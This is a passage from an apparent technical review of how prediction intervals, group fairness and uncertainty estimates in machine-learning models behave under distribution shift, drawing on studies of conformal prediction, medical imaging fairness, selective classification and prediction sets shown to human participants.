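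Prediction intervals can become much less reliable when the data change. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time. On new data from the training source, conformal methods achieved at least 94.6% coverage on each of seven datasets. The researchers then tested data from outside the training range, such as older concrete and faster ships, or from new conditions, such as an engine fault absent from the training data. Average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always gave an interval, including three conformal methods.

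One dataset shows why calibration on old data could not help. A model trained on buildings with glazing of up to 25% had to predict the heating load of buildings with 40%. Its predictions stayed at the level it had learned for 25%, averaging 22.8 kWh per square metre when the true average was 25.4. The conformal step adjusted the intervals by an amount suited to errors within the old range, and the adjusted intervals contained the true value only 4% of the time.

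Exchangeability can fail even without a new source. The engine data contained many readings from each engine. When Lawal and colleagues split the data by reading, the same engines supplied both training and calibration cases, so the calibration errors were too small. Coverage on new engines was up to six points lower than when they split the data by engine. A hospital whose patients often return should likewise split its data by patient.

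### Unequal coverage as fragility

A change in the mix of patients can also break the guarantee, even if the sets work exactly as well as before for every group. Suppose they contain the true outcome for 92% of a group that makes up 90% of the data, and for 72% of the remaining 10%. Overall coverage is

0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 72% = 90%

If the groups become equal in size, it is

0.5 × 92% + 0.5 × 72% = 82%

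The eight-point loss equals the 20-point gap between the groups multiplied by the 0.4 change in the smaller group's share. If only the smaller group remained, coverage would be 72%.

The gap in coverage is therefore a fairness problem from the start, and it also becomes a robustness problem when the mix of groups changes. Multicalibration for coverage addresses both problems, within the limits already described.

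Lawal and colleagues found similar gaps that were not visible in average results. Under a milder shift, in which the new data overlapped with the old, most methods had coverage 5 to 10 percentage points lower in the worst subgroup than overall. A standard conformal method covered 89% of cases on average but 79% in the worst subgroup.

### What the repairs cost

If the hospital knows the new mix of patients, it can use weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019. The method weights each past case by its density ratio, as in the covariate-shift version of multicalibration. The cut-off is the lowest score at which past cases scoring at or below it make up at least 90% of the total weight. That total includes the new patient's weight, and the new patient's score is treated as infinite because the outcome is still unknown.

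In the example, the weight is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for the smaller group and 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for the larger one. The new cut-off restores 90% coverage on average but does not equalise coverage between the groups. It has to be higher than the old one, so sets tend to grow in both groups.

Weighting also uses up data, because a few cases count for a lot. The effective sample size,

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

gives the number of equally weighted cases that would be about as informative. For 1,000 past patients in the example, it is 360. With only 40 past patients, four of them from the smaller group, the past cases have a total weight of 40, and a new patient from that group adds 5. Past scores then make up only 40/45, or 89%, of the total. They cannot reach 90%, so the set must include every possible answer.

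According to *KMM-CP* (2026), the exact guarantee holds only if the relation between records and outcomes stays the same, every kind of new patient occurs among the old ones, and the weights are known. In practice, analysts estimate the weights. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, adds that the guarantee is for average coverage over all the calibration samples a hospital might have drawn. Coverage with its actual sample may be lower, and a better method could not remove the part of this imprecision that comes from the shift itself.

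Lawal and colleagues tested the weighted method with estimated weights. On six datasets with a milder shift, it raised coverage from 91% to 95%, and from 83% to 92% in the worst subgroup, but gave no finite interval for 26% of cases. That share was 28% with the exact weights, so the missing intervals were due to small effective samples rather than poorly estimated weights. Under the severe shifts, the method gave no finite interval for 85% of cases on average. This is the right result when the old data contain little information about the new, but it leaves an engineer who needs a prediction without one. The few finite intervals can also be unreliable. For concrete older than any in the training data, the method gave finite intervals for only 3% of cases, and only 67% of those intervals contained the true value.

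For gradual drift, *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes another repair, which gives recent cases more weight and needs no estimate of the density ratio. This weighting also shrinks the effective sample. If each case counts 1% less than the one after it, the effective sample size never exceeds 199, however long the history. A hospital also waits 30 days to learn whether a patient has returned, so its most recent scores are always a month old.

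In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) calibrated on new cases without known outcomes, using the model's own predictions as stand-ins. This reduced the loss of coverage on image tests but made the prediction sets larger. In *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift*, Choi (2026) studied a method that also lets the relation between inputs and outcomes change, provided the change has a particular mathematical form. In a simulation that met the method's assumptions, adjusting the model's predictions as well as the weights made sets about 30% shorter than weighting alone, with coverage near the target. In other simulations, the same adjustment substantially reduced coverage, and it had no consistent benefit on real data.

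### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

Uncertainty estimates could still help with robustness by alerting staff that a case is unlike the training data. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory book, warns that detecting unfamiliar inputs and performing well on them are different problems that need very different approaches.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the usual detectors are unsuited even to recognising unfamiliar inputs. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns only what separates the two, so it may confidently label an aeroplane as a cat if the aeroplane shares the features that distinguish cats from dogs. It may also assign low confidence to a familiar image that contains both animals.

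In tests on 14 image models, confidence-based detectors passed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average when the threshold was set to pass 95% of familiar ones. For a language model trained on MultiNLI, at least 92% of examples from two other datasets passed. Another kind of detector measures how far an input's internal representation lies from those of the training data. In a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, this detector barely distinguished dogs from familiar images (AUROC 0.537), because training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs.

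Epistemic uncertainty reflects a lack of knowledge, but it can vanish while unfamiliar inputs still exist, because enough familiar data leaves only one plausible setting of the parameters. Li and colleagues conclude that ensembles and Bayesian methods do not solve this problem. Increasing model size reduced the problem only slowly.

Sørensen and colleagues' results are more encouraging. For one type of network, the best Bayesian methods raised the AUROC for detecting recordings of the new groups of animals from 0.72 to 0.83. One difference is that they averaged uncertainty over all 21,600 four-second windows in a 24-hour recording, whereas Li and colleagues judged single inputs. A hospital may also find it easier to notice that its patients as a whole have changed than to pick out one unusual patient. The model that detected the new groups best, an older sleep-scoring system with an AUROC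 of 0.88, gave worse probabilities on them than nearly all the other models.

Weighted conformal prediction avoids part of Li and colleagues' objection because the weights can be estimated with a classifier trained specifically to tell old inputs from new ones, as Lawal and colleagues did. This approach requires a sample of new inputs, and it cannot detect concept shift. If a hospital starts phoning heart patients at home, their outcomes may change while their records look the same as before, so a classifier that examines only the records cannot detect the change.

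### Shared methods and joint gains

Ensembles and pretraining can improve both accuracy and calibration on new data, so robustness and uncertainty estimation share some methods. But higher accuracy could explain part of the improvement in calibration. Methods that target only uncertainty are a better test of whether the two properties are linked.

Roschewitz and colleagues added a few photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the data used for temperature scaling. Single models became better calibrated under shift but often worse calibrated on the original source. Their accuracy stayed the same, because temperature scaling cannot change it. Combining two training penalties on high confidence halved the calibration error under shift on two tasks, with little effect on accuracy. Uncertainty estimates can therefore improve without a gain in robustness.

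Li and colleagues trained a network to be uncertain about a large set of unrelated images. It became better at detecting most kinds of unfamiliar images, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar ones fell by more than 10%. They see a deeper conflict between robustness and detection, because a robust model should give the same answer for a photograph and a drawing of a cat, and so its output should not reveal which it received. A hospital that wants a model to work for new patients and also to flag them as new may need two separate tools.

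Success on old data is a poor guide to whether predictions or uncertainty estimates will hold elsewhere. When Lawal and colleagues tuned their methods on the training source, improvements there in a score that combines interval width and coverage were correlated with improvements under mild shift (a rank correlation of 0.40) but barely with those under severe shift (0.04). A hospital needs outcomes from its new patients to know whether the predictions or the uncertainty estimates still hold.

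## Whether fairness holds when the data change

A model that serves groups equally well at one hospital may not do so at another. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a model to recognise skin conditions from photographs, using 12,024 cases from a US teledermatology service. They counted a prediction as correct if the true condition was among the model's top three suggestions. The difference in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served age groups was about one percentage point for US patients, but almost 13 points for patients in Colombia.

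A much larger study of chest X-rays examined how often this happens and whether correcting a model for fairness beforehand prevents it, since results from one model can't establish either.

### Chest X-rays from six sources

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on X-rays from a Boston hospital. They covered every combination of:

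- four tasks, which were to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, or no abnormality at all
- four attributes, which were age, race, sex, and sex combined with race
- six training algorithms
- 12 settings for each algorithm, with three runs of each

One algorithm is ordinary training. Two others, balanced sampling and group DRO, give more weight to rare or badly served groups. Two adversarial methods penalise a model if a second network can tell a patient's group from the model's internal features. The last averages a network's parameters over the course of training. Yang and colleagues then tested the models on five other X-ray collections, two from Maryland and one each from California, Spain and Vietnam.

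They measured fairness by the error most likely to leave a sick patient untreated. This is a false negative for the three diseases, but a false positive for "no abnormality", where it means declaring a sick patient healthy. The fairness gap is the difference in that error rate between two groups: patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40, Black and White patients, women and men, or Black women and White men.

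Ordinary training produced gaps of up to 30 percentage points between the age groups. For enlarged hearts the age gap was 20 points, and some group DRO and adversarial models closed it while keeping a similar AUROC. Zong and colleagues had found no significant advantage for such methods across ten medical datasets. But Yang and colleagues used an easier test, since they looked for the best trade-off that any of their models reached on one large dataset.

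Accuracy carried over to the other collections fairly well: for all 16 pairs of task and attribute, models with a higher AUROC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUROC elsewhere. Fairness was much less predictable. When the task was fluid around the lungs and the attribute was age, the correlation between a model's fairness gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere was 0.98. When the task was a collapsed lung and the attribute was sex combined with race, it was −0.50, so the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 correlations were negative, and three more were positive but below 0.5. Fairness in Boston predicted fairness elsewhere well in only about half the cases, and a developer with only the Boston data could not have known which ones. Even a high correlation shows only that the models kept their order, and all their gaps could still have grown.

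Yang and colleagues explain such changes by splitting the new gap into parts:

gap at the new hospital = gap at the old hospital + change in group 1's error − change in group 2's error

In one case, a model trained in California to recognise healthy X-rays was applied in Boston. The share of sick patients whom it declared healthy was 3.9 percentage points higher in Boston than in California among women, and 0.8 points higher among men. The gap between women and men therefore grew from close to zero to 3.2 points.

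This formula gives an exact link between robustness and fairness. If a model's error rates stay the same in every group, its fairness gaps stay the same too. Stable average error does not guarantee this, because a rise in one group's error can cancel out a fall in another's. Robustness isn't necessary either, since a model whose error rises by five percentage points in every group keeps the same gaps.

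Closing the gaps in Boston also had drawbacks that did not show up in the AUROC. On the task of recognising healthy X-rays, models with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration error between the same groups. The correlation was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex, −0.64 for race and −0.45 for sex combined with race. Some conflict of this kind was likely, given the proof that calibration and equal error rates are incompatible when base rates differ. The AUROC does not measure calibration because it depends only on how a model ranks patients. On this task and on recognising fluid around the lungs, the fairer models also did worse on two other measures of accuracy, average precision and the F1 score.

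### Choosing a model without data from the new site

The fairest model in Boston may not be the fairest elsewhere, so a hospital needs some other rule for choosing one. Yang and colleagues tried eight rules that use only data from the training hospital. They considered only models with an AUROC close to that of the best ordinary model. For 42 combinations of new dataset, task and attribute, they compared each rule's choice with the model that turned out to be fairest at the new site.

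Choosing the model whose internal features contained the least information about the patient's group worked better than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. The measure was how accurately a simple classifier could guess the group from those features. Similarly, one of the adversarial methods, which remove this information during training, had the smallest average gap at new sites.

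The evidence for this rule is weaker than its statistics suggest. Yang and colleagues report a P value of about 10⁻⁹³ for the comparison between the two rules, which is far too small to come from 42 results. The test seems to compare 1,000 random resamples of those results, and adding resamples lowers the P value without adding evidence. The 42 results also overlap, because they share a training hospital and many test images.

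### Reweighting and its side effects

Singh and colleagues found in 2021 that fairness suffered under distribution shift in tabular data too. They trained gradient boosting, random forests, logistic regression and neural networks on eight datasets covering subjects such as mortgages, poverty and medical spending. For seven of these, they also tested the models on a separate part of the data. For example, they trained models to predict who had a bank account in Kenya, Rwanda and Tanzania, and tested them in Uganda. They measured fairness as the ratio between two groups' rates of favourable predictions, a form of demographic parity.

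Even without a shift, fairness depended heavily on the type of model. In the mortgage data, lenders had approved 94.1% of White and 85.7% of Black applicants. The ratio of the Black approval rate to the White approval rate was 0.95 with gradient boosting but only 0.25 with logistic regression.

Singh and colleagues then reweighted the training data, counting some cases more than others to make favourable outcomes equally common in both groups. This substantially reduced bias, with a small loss of accuracy for most model types, and the pattern was similar on the shifted data. However, it tended to lower adversarial robustness, sometimes markedly. They measured this as the smallest change to a record that an attacker would need to alter the prediction. The result suggests a trade-off between fairness and one kind of robustness, but they estimated that robustness from only 20 records in each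 run.

One of their datasets shows how a correction can be wrong for a new population. Among people in the US census data who were born in the United States, 26.9% of White people and 13.9% of others earned more than $50,000. To correct for this gap, reweighting would count each high earner in the second group about 1.8 times. But among people born elsewhere, 17.4% of White people and 23% of others earned that much, so the same weights would favour the group that already did better.

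### Why the type of shift matters

In *Algorithmic Fairness Generalization under Covariate and Dependence Shifts Simultaneously*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) define dependence shift as a change in the relation between the outcome and the protected attribute. In their example, most men are not cooking in one set of kitchen photographs but are cooking in another. A model that has learned to associate men with not cooking will make unequal errors on the second set.

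Whether a shift affects fairness depends on which part of the data changes and how the hospital measures fairness. Schrouff and colleagues set out conditions under which some fairness gaps cannot change. The following table shows what these conditions and similar reasoning imply for the readmission model.

| What differs at the new hospital | What stays the same | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
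| The sizes of the groups | Records and outcomes within each group | Demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration within groups |
| How many patients return in each group (label shift) | The records of those who return and of those who do not, in each group | Equalized odds |
| The mix of records within each group (covariate shift) | The chance of return for a given record and group | None of the three in general |
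| The chance of return for a given record (concept shift) | The mix of records within each group | Demographic parity |

Demographic parity still holds when outcomes change but patients' features do not, because it does not depend on outcomes. If a hospital starts phoning Black heart patients at home and fewer of them return, the model flags the same patients as before, so the flag rates do not change. But more of the flags are wrong, and equalized odds and calibration may both fail. Calibration within groups can also hold under covariate shift if the model is multicalibrated for a rich enough family of groups.

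*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) uses the same vocabulary for differences between groups at a single hospital. Label shift means that a disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both, while presentation shift means that it is equally common but looks different. Moving to a new hospital adds differences between the hospitals to those between the groups.

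Schrouff and colleagues tested which parts of the data differed between the US and Colombia and found several types of shift at once, in patients' ages, in how common some medical conditions were at a given age, and in the photographs themselves. The data met none of the requirements for a stable fairness gap.

One study trained a model on general intensive-care units to predict which patients would stay more than three days, then tested it on specialised heart units in the same Boston medical centre. Its accuracy differed by about seven points between age groups in both types of unit, but the groups it served worse changed. Patients aged 45 to 64 were among the worse served in the general units but among the better served in the heart units.

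A hospital in this position might correct the model for age. Schrouff and colleagues adjusted its predictions to satisfy equalized odds in the general units, where the accuracy gap between age groups fell from about 7 points to 0.8. In the heart units, the gap rose to 11.4 points and the violation of equalized odds grew from 0.05 to 0.16. The correction compensated for a pattern of errors that did not exist in the heart units. It could not have accounted for the new pattern, because the model's data did not include the reason for a patient's admission, which drives most of the differences between units.

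### What theory guarantees when the shift is bounded

No correction can keep a model fair under every shift in the data, but a hospital may be able to limit how unfair its model could become. In *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) prove upper limits on the unfairness of any fixed model when a maximum size is set for the shift.

Their result for label shift follows from simple arithmetic. In a group where a share p of patients return, the share that the model flags is

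p × (true-positive rate) + (1 − p) × (false-positive rate)

The true-positive rate is the share of returning patients whom the model flags. Under label shift neither rate changes, so if p changes by an amount b, the flagged share changes by b times the difference between the two rates. For LACE in Maryland this difference is 37% − 16% = 21 points for Black patients and 28% − 11% = 17 points for White patients. If readmission rates may change by up to five points in each group, the gap in flag rates can grow by at most

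0.05 × 21 + 0.05 × 17 = 1.9 points

The current gap is 5.7 points, so it cannot exceed 7.6.

The guarantee is weaker for more accurate models. If a model flagged 90% of returning patients and 10% of the others in both groups, the same shift could add eight points to the gap. Chen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and guaranteed fairness. The trade-off applies to demographic parity, which even a perfect model violates when base rates differ, but not to equalized odds.

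For covariate shift they prove that

new gap ≤ old gap + Σ over groups √(β(1 − β) × Var(w))

where β is the share of the group that the model flags and w is the density ratio within the group. Suppose half of the records in each group become 1.5 times as common and the other half become half as common. The variance of w is then 0.25, and the bound lets LACE's gap grow by 36 points. The largest possible increase is actually about 16 points, because the flagged share of each group can rise or fall by at most half. The bound is loose here because it uses only the variance of w.

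Chen and colleagues compared their bounds with real changes in 1.6 million US census records, using models that predict income and measuring the gap between women and men. Changes within a state between 2014 and 2018 looked most like label shift. The bound for label shift overestimated how much the gap grew but had the right order of magnitude. Differences between states looked more like covariate shift, for which the bound on demographic parity was useful only at some decision thresholds. The bounds do not cover shifts that combine the two types, such as the one between the US and Colombia.

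*From Fragile to Certified* (2025) describes an audit that does not require its user to name the type of shift. It computes the worst unfairness over every distribution within a small distance of the data, as distributionally robust optimisation does for loss. In each of 10,000 tests on a credit dataset, the audit's designers drew 1,000 cases and trained a model. Fairness measured on the sample varied widely, but the worst-case figure was usually above the model's true unfairness on the full dataset, as a safe estimate should be. However, the full dataset was not a new population, so the test only checks protection against an unlucky sample.

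### Generated images and joint gains

Fairness corrections have so far seemed likely to fail in a new place. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) improved both the accuracy and the fairness of a diagnostic model by adding artificial images to the real ones in its training data. To make the artificial images, they trained a diffusion model, a network that learns to produce realistic images, on real medical images. They sometimes specified both a diagnosis and an attribute such as the patient's sex when generating images, so that groups appeared equally often.

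The chest X-ray classifier was trained on a Californian collection and tested on one from Maryland. On the new data, the average AUROC for five conditions improved by 5.2% relative to the baseline, and the gap in AUROC between women and men shrank by 44.6%. The diffusion model was not trained on any images from Maryland. This is good evidence that robustness and fairness can improve together, although the higher accuracy could explain part of the smaller gap.

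The gains for skin images were larger but harder to interpret. Ktena and colleagues kept at most 100 training images from the less common sex to make the imbalance severe. With artificial images, the model caught 63.5% more cases of three skin cancers in Australian patients than the baseline did, and the gap between the sexes was 7.5 times smaller. But the less common sex in the training data was the more common one in the Australian data, so any improvement for that group also raised overall performance. The diffusion model that generated the artificial images was also trained on Australian images without diagnoses. A hospital choosing a model in advance would not have such images.

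In a third test, on tissue images from different hospitals, a much simpler method, randomly changing the images' colours, achieved most of the gain. Combining generated images with these colour changes made the model 48.5% more accurate, in relative terms, than the baseline on images from a new hospital, but only 3.2% more accurate than colour changes alone. On the skin images, combining several standard alterations, such as rotations and colour changes, improved performance but made the models less fair.

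Ktena and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Yang and colleagues. In their X-ray and skin tests, Ktena and colleagues measured gaps in AUROC or cancer detection but did not check calibration. Their method adds variety to the training data, whereas most of the algorithms that Yang and colleagues tested reweight the same images or remove information from them. Ktena and colleagues warn that a diffusion model can reproduce biases in its own training data, and that generated images do not replace collecting real ones.

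### Tests since 2025

Newer benchmarks suggest that methods designed for fairness under shift have not solved the problem. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Face4FairShifts*, collected 100,000 images of faces in four styles: photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained models on three styles to recognise whether a person is elderly, then tested them on the fourth. With six methods designed for fairness under shift, the rate of "elderly" predictions differed between men and women by an average of 12 to 16 percentage points. When the researchers removed the shift by mixing all the styles, five ordinary fairness methods had differences of 7 to 9 points. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different methods.

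Zhao and colleagues' method, FEDORA, had the smallest demographic parity gap for both sex and race. It separates an image's content from its style and sensitive attribute, then generates training images with new combinations of these. It beat the next best method by at most half a percentage point, and two of its inventors also worked on the benchmark. Changing from photographs to cartoons is also more extreme than the changes most hospitals will face.

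Other recent work studies foundation models, large pretrained networks that developers adapt to many tasks. *FairLLaVA* (2026) compares models that write reports on chest X-rays. The general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B had the smallest gaps in report quality by race and age, but it scored 16.1 for overall quality, compared with 34.3 for a model the researchers trained for both quality and fairness. On a Spanish X-ray collection, their training method also reduced the gaps substantially and kept quality close to the best alternative's.

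*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) more directly challenges the rule for choosing models that Yang and colleagues proposed. The rule makes sense if a model that encodes a patient's race also uses it and therefore serves racial groups unequally. Kim, Kim and colleagues measured encoding, use and unequal service separately, using Boston X-rays from the same source. They first tested how well a simple classifier could predict race from a foundation model's features. They then removed the part of the features that a linear formula could predict from race, and retrained the diagnostic step.

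Black and White patients could be told apart with an average AUROC of 0.83, but removing information about race lowered diagnostic AUROC by only 0.0015. The average gap in diagnostic AUROC between racial groups was much larger, at 0.069. DINOv2, one of the two models that relied most on race, had the smallest racial gap, and the model that relied on race least had one of the largest. Removing age and two heart conditions that were closely tied to the diagnoses lowered AUROC by 0.026 and did not narrow the gaps by sex or age.

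These results weaken the explanation for the rule more than the rule itself. The researchers removed only linear traces of race, and a neural network could still predict race from what remained (AUROC 0.91). They also measured gaps in AUROC instead of error rates, and did not test the models at another hospital. They say that test remains to be done because no other public X-ray collection has the linked health records their analysis needs.

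*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reports that removing demographic information can also create a new bias. The paper tests methods that do this on tabular data and chest X-rays. In some tests, the researchers widened the gap between the groups' base rates by deleting half or three-quarters of the positive cases from the group with the lower rate. To see how unequal base rates can lead to bias, suppose 20% of older patients and 5% of younger ones have a disease, and the two groups are equally large. A score with no trace of age must have the same average in both groups. If that average is 12.5%, which is right for all patients together, it is too low for the older patients and too high for the younger ones.

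## Whether fairness and good uncertainty estimates help or harm each other

Yang and colleagues' X-ray models with smaller gaps in error rates between groups tended to have larger gaps in calibration error. This conflict is partly unavoidable when base rates differ between groups. But fairness can also mean equal accuracy, and uncertainty estimates can also be used to pick out predictions that a clinician should check. No theorem rules out a model that does well on both of these, so whether they conflict in practice is largely a question for experiments.

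### What fairness training does to confidence

Mehta, Shui and Arbel (2023), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis*, compared three kinds of training. One was ordinary training, one used equal numbers of cases from each group, and one was group DRO. For each prediction they also estimated the model's uncertainty, using three networks and 20 runs of dropout on each. They then removed the most uncertain predictions step by step and recomputed the fairness gap among the rest:

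gap at threshold τ = |performance in group 0 − performance in group 1|, for predictions with uncertainty below τ

If a model assigns high uncertainty to most of its mistakes in the worse-served group, discarding uncertain predictions should shrink the performance gap between the groups. If the gap grows, the model is making more confident mistakes in one group than in the other.

| Task and groups | Ordinary training | Balanced data | Group DRO |
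|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing skin lesions (patients aged 60 and over, and under 60) | Large gap, which shrinks | Smaller gap, which grows | Large gap, with mixed results across diagnoses |
| Outlining whole brain tumours (large and small tumours) | Gap shrinks | Smaller gap, which grows | Gap shrinks |
| Predicting two Alzheimer's test scores from brain scans (patients under 70, and 70 and over) | Gap shrinks for one score only | Slightly smaller gap, which grows for both scores | Smallest gap, which shrinks |

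On skin lesions, balancing the data seemed to make the model fairer, although it lowered accuracy in both age groups. Removing uncertain predictions then raised accuracy in both groups but widened the gap between them. The unfairness was therefore greatest among the confident predictions, which clinicians are least likely to check. For two parts of the brain tumours, removing uncertain areas instead lowered the balanced model's performance in both groups.

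Mehta and colleagues conclude that making a model fairer can leave it with poor uncertainty estimates. Their results are stronger evidence against balancing the data than against fairness training in general. They balanced the data by discarding cases from the larger group, which left 8,332 of 18,850 skin images, 60 of 198 brain tumour scans and 326 of 603 Alzheimer's patients. A model trained on so much less data could well have worse uncertainty estimates even if the data had been cut for some other reason. Group DRO kept all the data, and on the Alzheimer's scores it improved accuracy, fairness and the usefulness of the uncertainty estimates together. The brain tumour test is also weak evidence about fairness between people, because the researchers grouped the cases by tumour size after finding no gap between imaging centres.

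### Who benefits when a model declines to answer

With ordinary training, declining uncertain cases made the skin model fairer. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found the opposite on five datasets in which a misleading feature usually appears with the right answer. Three were the Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI tasks on which Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO. Another involved detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then misses fluid in patients without one, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

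Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models answered fewer cases. On MultiNLI, when the model answered only the half of cases it was more confident about, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, accuracy in the worst group fell because the model was more likely to be wrong about people in that group when it was more confident.

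Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin of a prediction, which is the model's confidence if the prediction is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. On their scale, a confidence of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, and a confidence of 1 to about 88%. A model that declines every case with confidence below τ has an accuracy on the remaining cases of

P(margin ≥ τ) / [P(margin ≥ τ) + P(margin ≤ −τ)]

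The table shows this formula's results for three invented groups whose margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The model answers only when its confidence is at least 1.

| Average margin in the group | Accuracy on all cases | Share of cases answered | Accuracy on answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 33% | 68% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 33% | 32% |

The same rule adds 12 points for the best-served group and 8 for the next, but subtracts 8 for the last. Jones and colleagues prove that, for normal distributions and a wider class of symmetric ones, declining more cases steadily raises accuracy in any group where the model starts above 50% and lowers it in any group where the model starts below 50%.

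They also compared each model with an imaginary one that makes the same numbers of right and wrong predictions but declines cases without regard to group. The real models did worse than the imaginary ones in the worst group. To do at least as well, a model needs enough borderline predictions in that group. For example, if it errs on 40% of the worst group and 5% of everyone else, borderline predictions must be at least eight times as common in the worst group. Simulated groups rarely met this condition.

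Group DRO largely solved the problem by bringing the groups' accuracies close together before the model declined any cases. Accuracy in the worst group then improved on all five datasets as the model declined more cases. Here fairness training made uncertainty estimates more useful for the groups on which the model had been least accurate, though it required group labels during training.

Letting a model decline uncertain cases may not equalise its decisions across groups, even when it makes the model more accurate for everyone. *FairlyUncertain* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2024) presents a benchmark of ten datasets for studying fairness and uncertainty together. On US census data, an ordinary model predicting income had an error rate of 22%, and its rate of favourable predictions differed between two demographic groups by 18 percentage points. Declining the most uncertain 17% of cases cut the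 error rate to 18%, but the difference between groups was 19 points. A standard fairness method that sets a different threshold for each group reduced the difference to 3 points, with an error rate of 23%. Across the benchmark, declining uncertain cases affected this difference about as unpredictably as declining cases at random.

### Equal coverage and the people who use it

A hospital can give clinicians a prediction set for every patient instead of declining some cases. *With Malice Towards None* (Romano, Barber and colleagues, 2019) proposes that these sets should contain the truth equally often in every group, for example 90% of the time, which an analyst achieves by calibrating them separately for each group. For numerical predictions, the sets are intervals, and a long interval shows that the model has little information about this kind of person. If one group's intervals are longer,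 Romano and colleagues think the user should collect more data. Equal coverage therefore treats reporting uncertainty honestly as a form of fairness, and it also protects overall coverage when the mix of groups changes.

Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) argue in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* that equal coverage can hurt the group it is meant to protect. Suppose a diagnostic model is better at recognising disease in group A than in group B, and a single cut-off gives 94% coverage in A and 86% in B. To bring both to 90%, the analyst has to add diagnoses to B's sets and remove some from A's. Doctors then get shorter sets for A, which the model already served well, and longer sets for B. Earlier experiments found that people decide more accurately with short sets, especially those with a single answer.

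The experiment had 600 paid online participants, 200 for each of three tasks. The tasks were to name a person's occupation from a photograph shown for one second, to name a person's occupation from a short biography, and to name the emotion in an actor's voice. Each participant answered 50 questions. A quarter of the participants had no help, and the others each saw one of three kinds of prediction set, all designed for 90% coverage overall. Ordinary conformal sets use one cut-off for everyone, equal-coverage sets use a separate cut-off for each group, and average-k sets are designed to make the fewest errors at a given average size.

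The researchers grouped the people in the photographs, biographies and recordings, not the participants. To measure how much the sets helped with a group, they divided the odds of a correct answer with the sets by the odds without them. The last column of the table compares the group with which the sets helped most to the group with which they helped least, so 1 means the sets helped equally with every group.

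| Task and groups | Kind of set | Gap in coverage (points) | Gap in average set size | Disparity in help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, by age | Ordinary | 11.4 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| | Equal coverage | 2.6 | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| | Average-k | 5.8 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Biographies, by sex | Ordinary | 2.7 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| | Equal coverage | 0.0 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| | Average-k | 3.3 | 0.01 | 1.34 |
| Voices, by sex | Ordinary | 3.9 | 0.07 | 1.01 |
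| | Equal coverage | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.28 |
| | Average-k | 2.8 | 0.12 | 1.02 |

Equal-coverage sets increased the disparity more than ordinary sets did in all three tasks. In the photograph task, they raised the odds of a correct answer by 37% for younger people and lowered them by 9% for older people, although the decrease was not statistically significant. Each task had only 50 participants for each kind of set, so the individual figures are imprecise, and the agreement between the three tasks is better evidence than any one of them.

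Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalising the average size of the sets instead, or how often a set contains a single answer, because both were associated with smaller disparities across the experiments. But on the biographies, average-k sets were almost exactly the same size for women and men and still had the highest disparity for that task, 1.34. Participants also had to choose a single answer without gathering more information. A doctor who sees a long list of diagnoses can order another test, and in that case a longer set might help the patient.

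Some of the same researchers later replaced the human participants with large language models, which let them test more datasets and methods (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Procedure*). They first checked that the language models reproduced the main human result, a larger disparity with equal coverage than with ordinary sets. Equal set sizes again went with fairer outcomes, and equal coverage often went with less fair ones. The researchers favour a method that clusters the possible answers by how hard they are to predict and sets a cut-off for each cluster. Because the cut-offs are the same for every protected group, they can be calibrated on everyone's data, which avoids the unstable cut-offs that result from small groups. However, the evidence about people still comes from the first experiment.

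Average set size can mislead too. *Tilted Mondrian* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, October 2026), which again involves some of the same researchers, shows that the comparison between two groups can reverse when analysts look at smaller categories.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Average set size in the skin clinic | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Average set size in the neurology clinic | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Share who attend the skin clinic | 80% | 20% |
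| Average set size overall | 1.6 | 2.6 |

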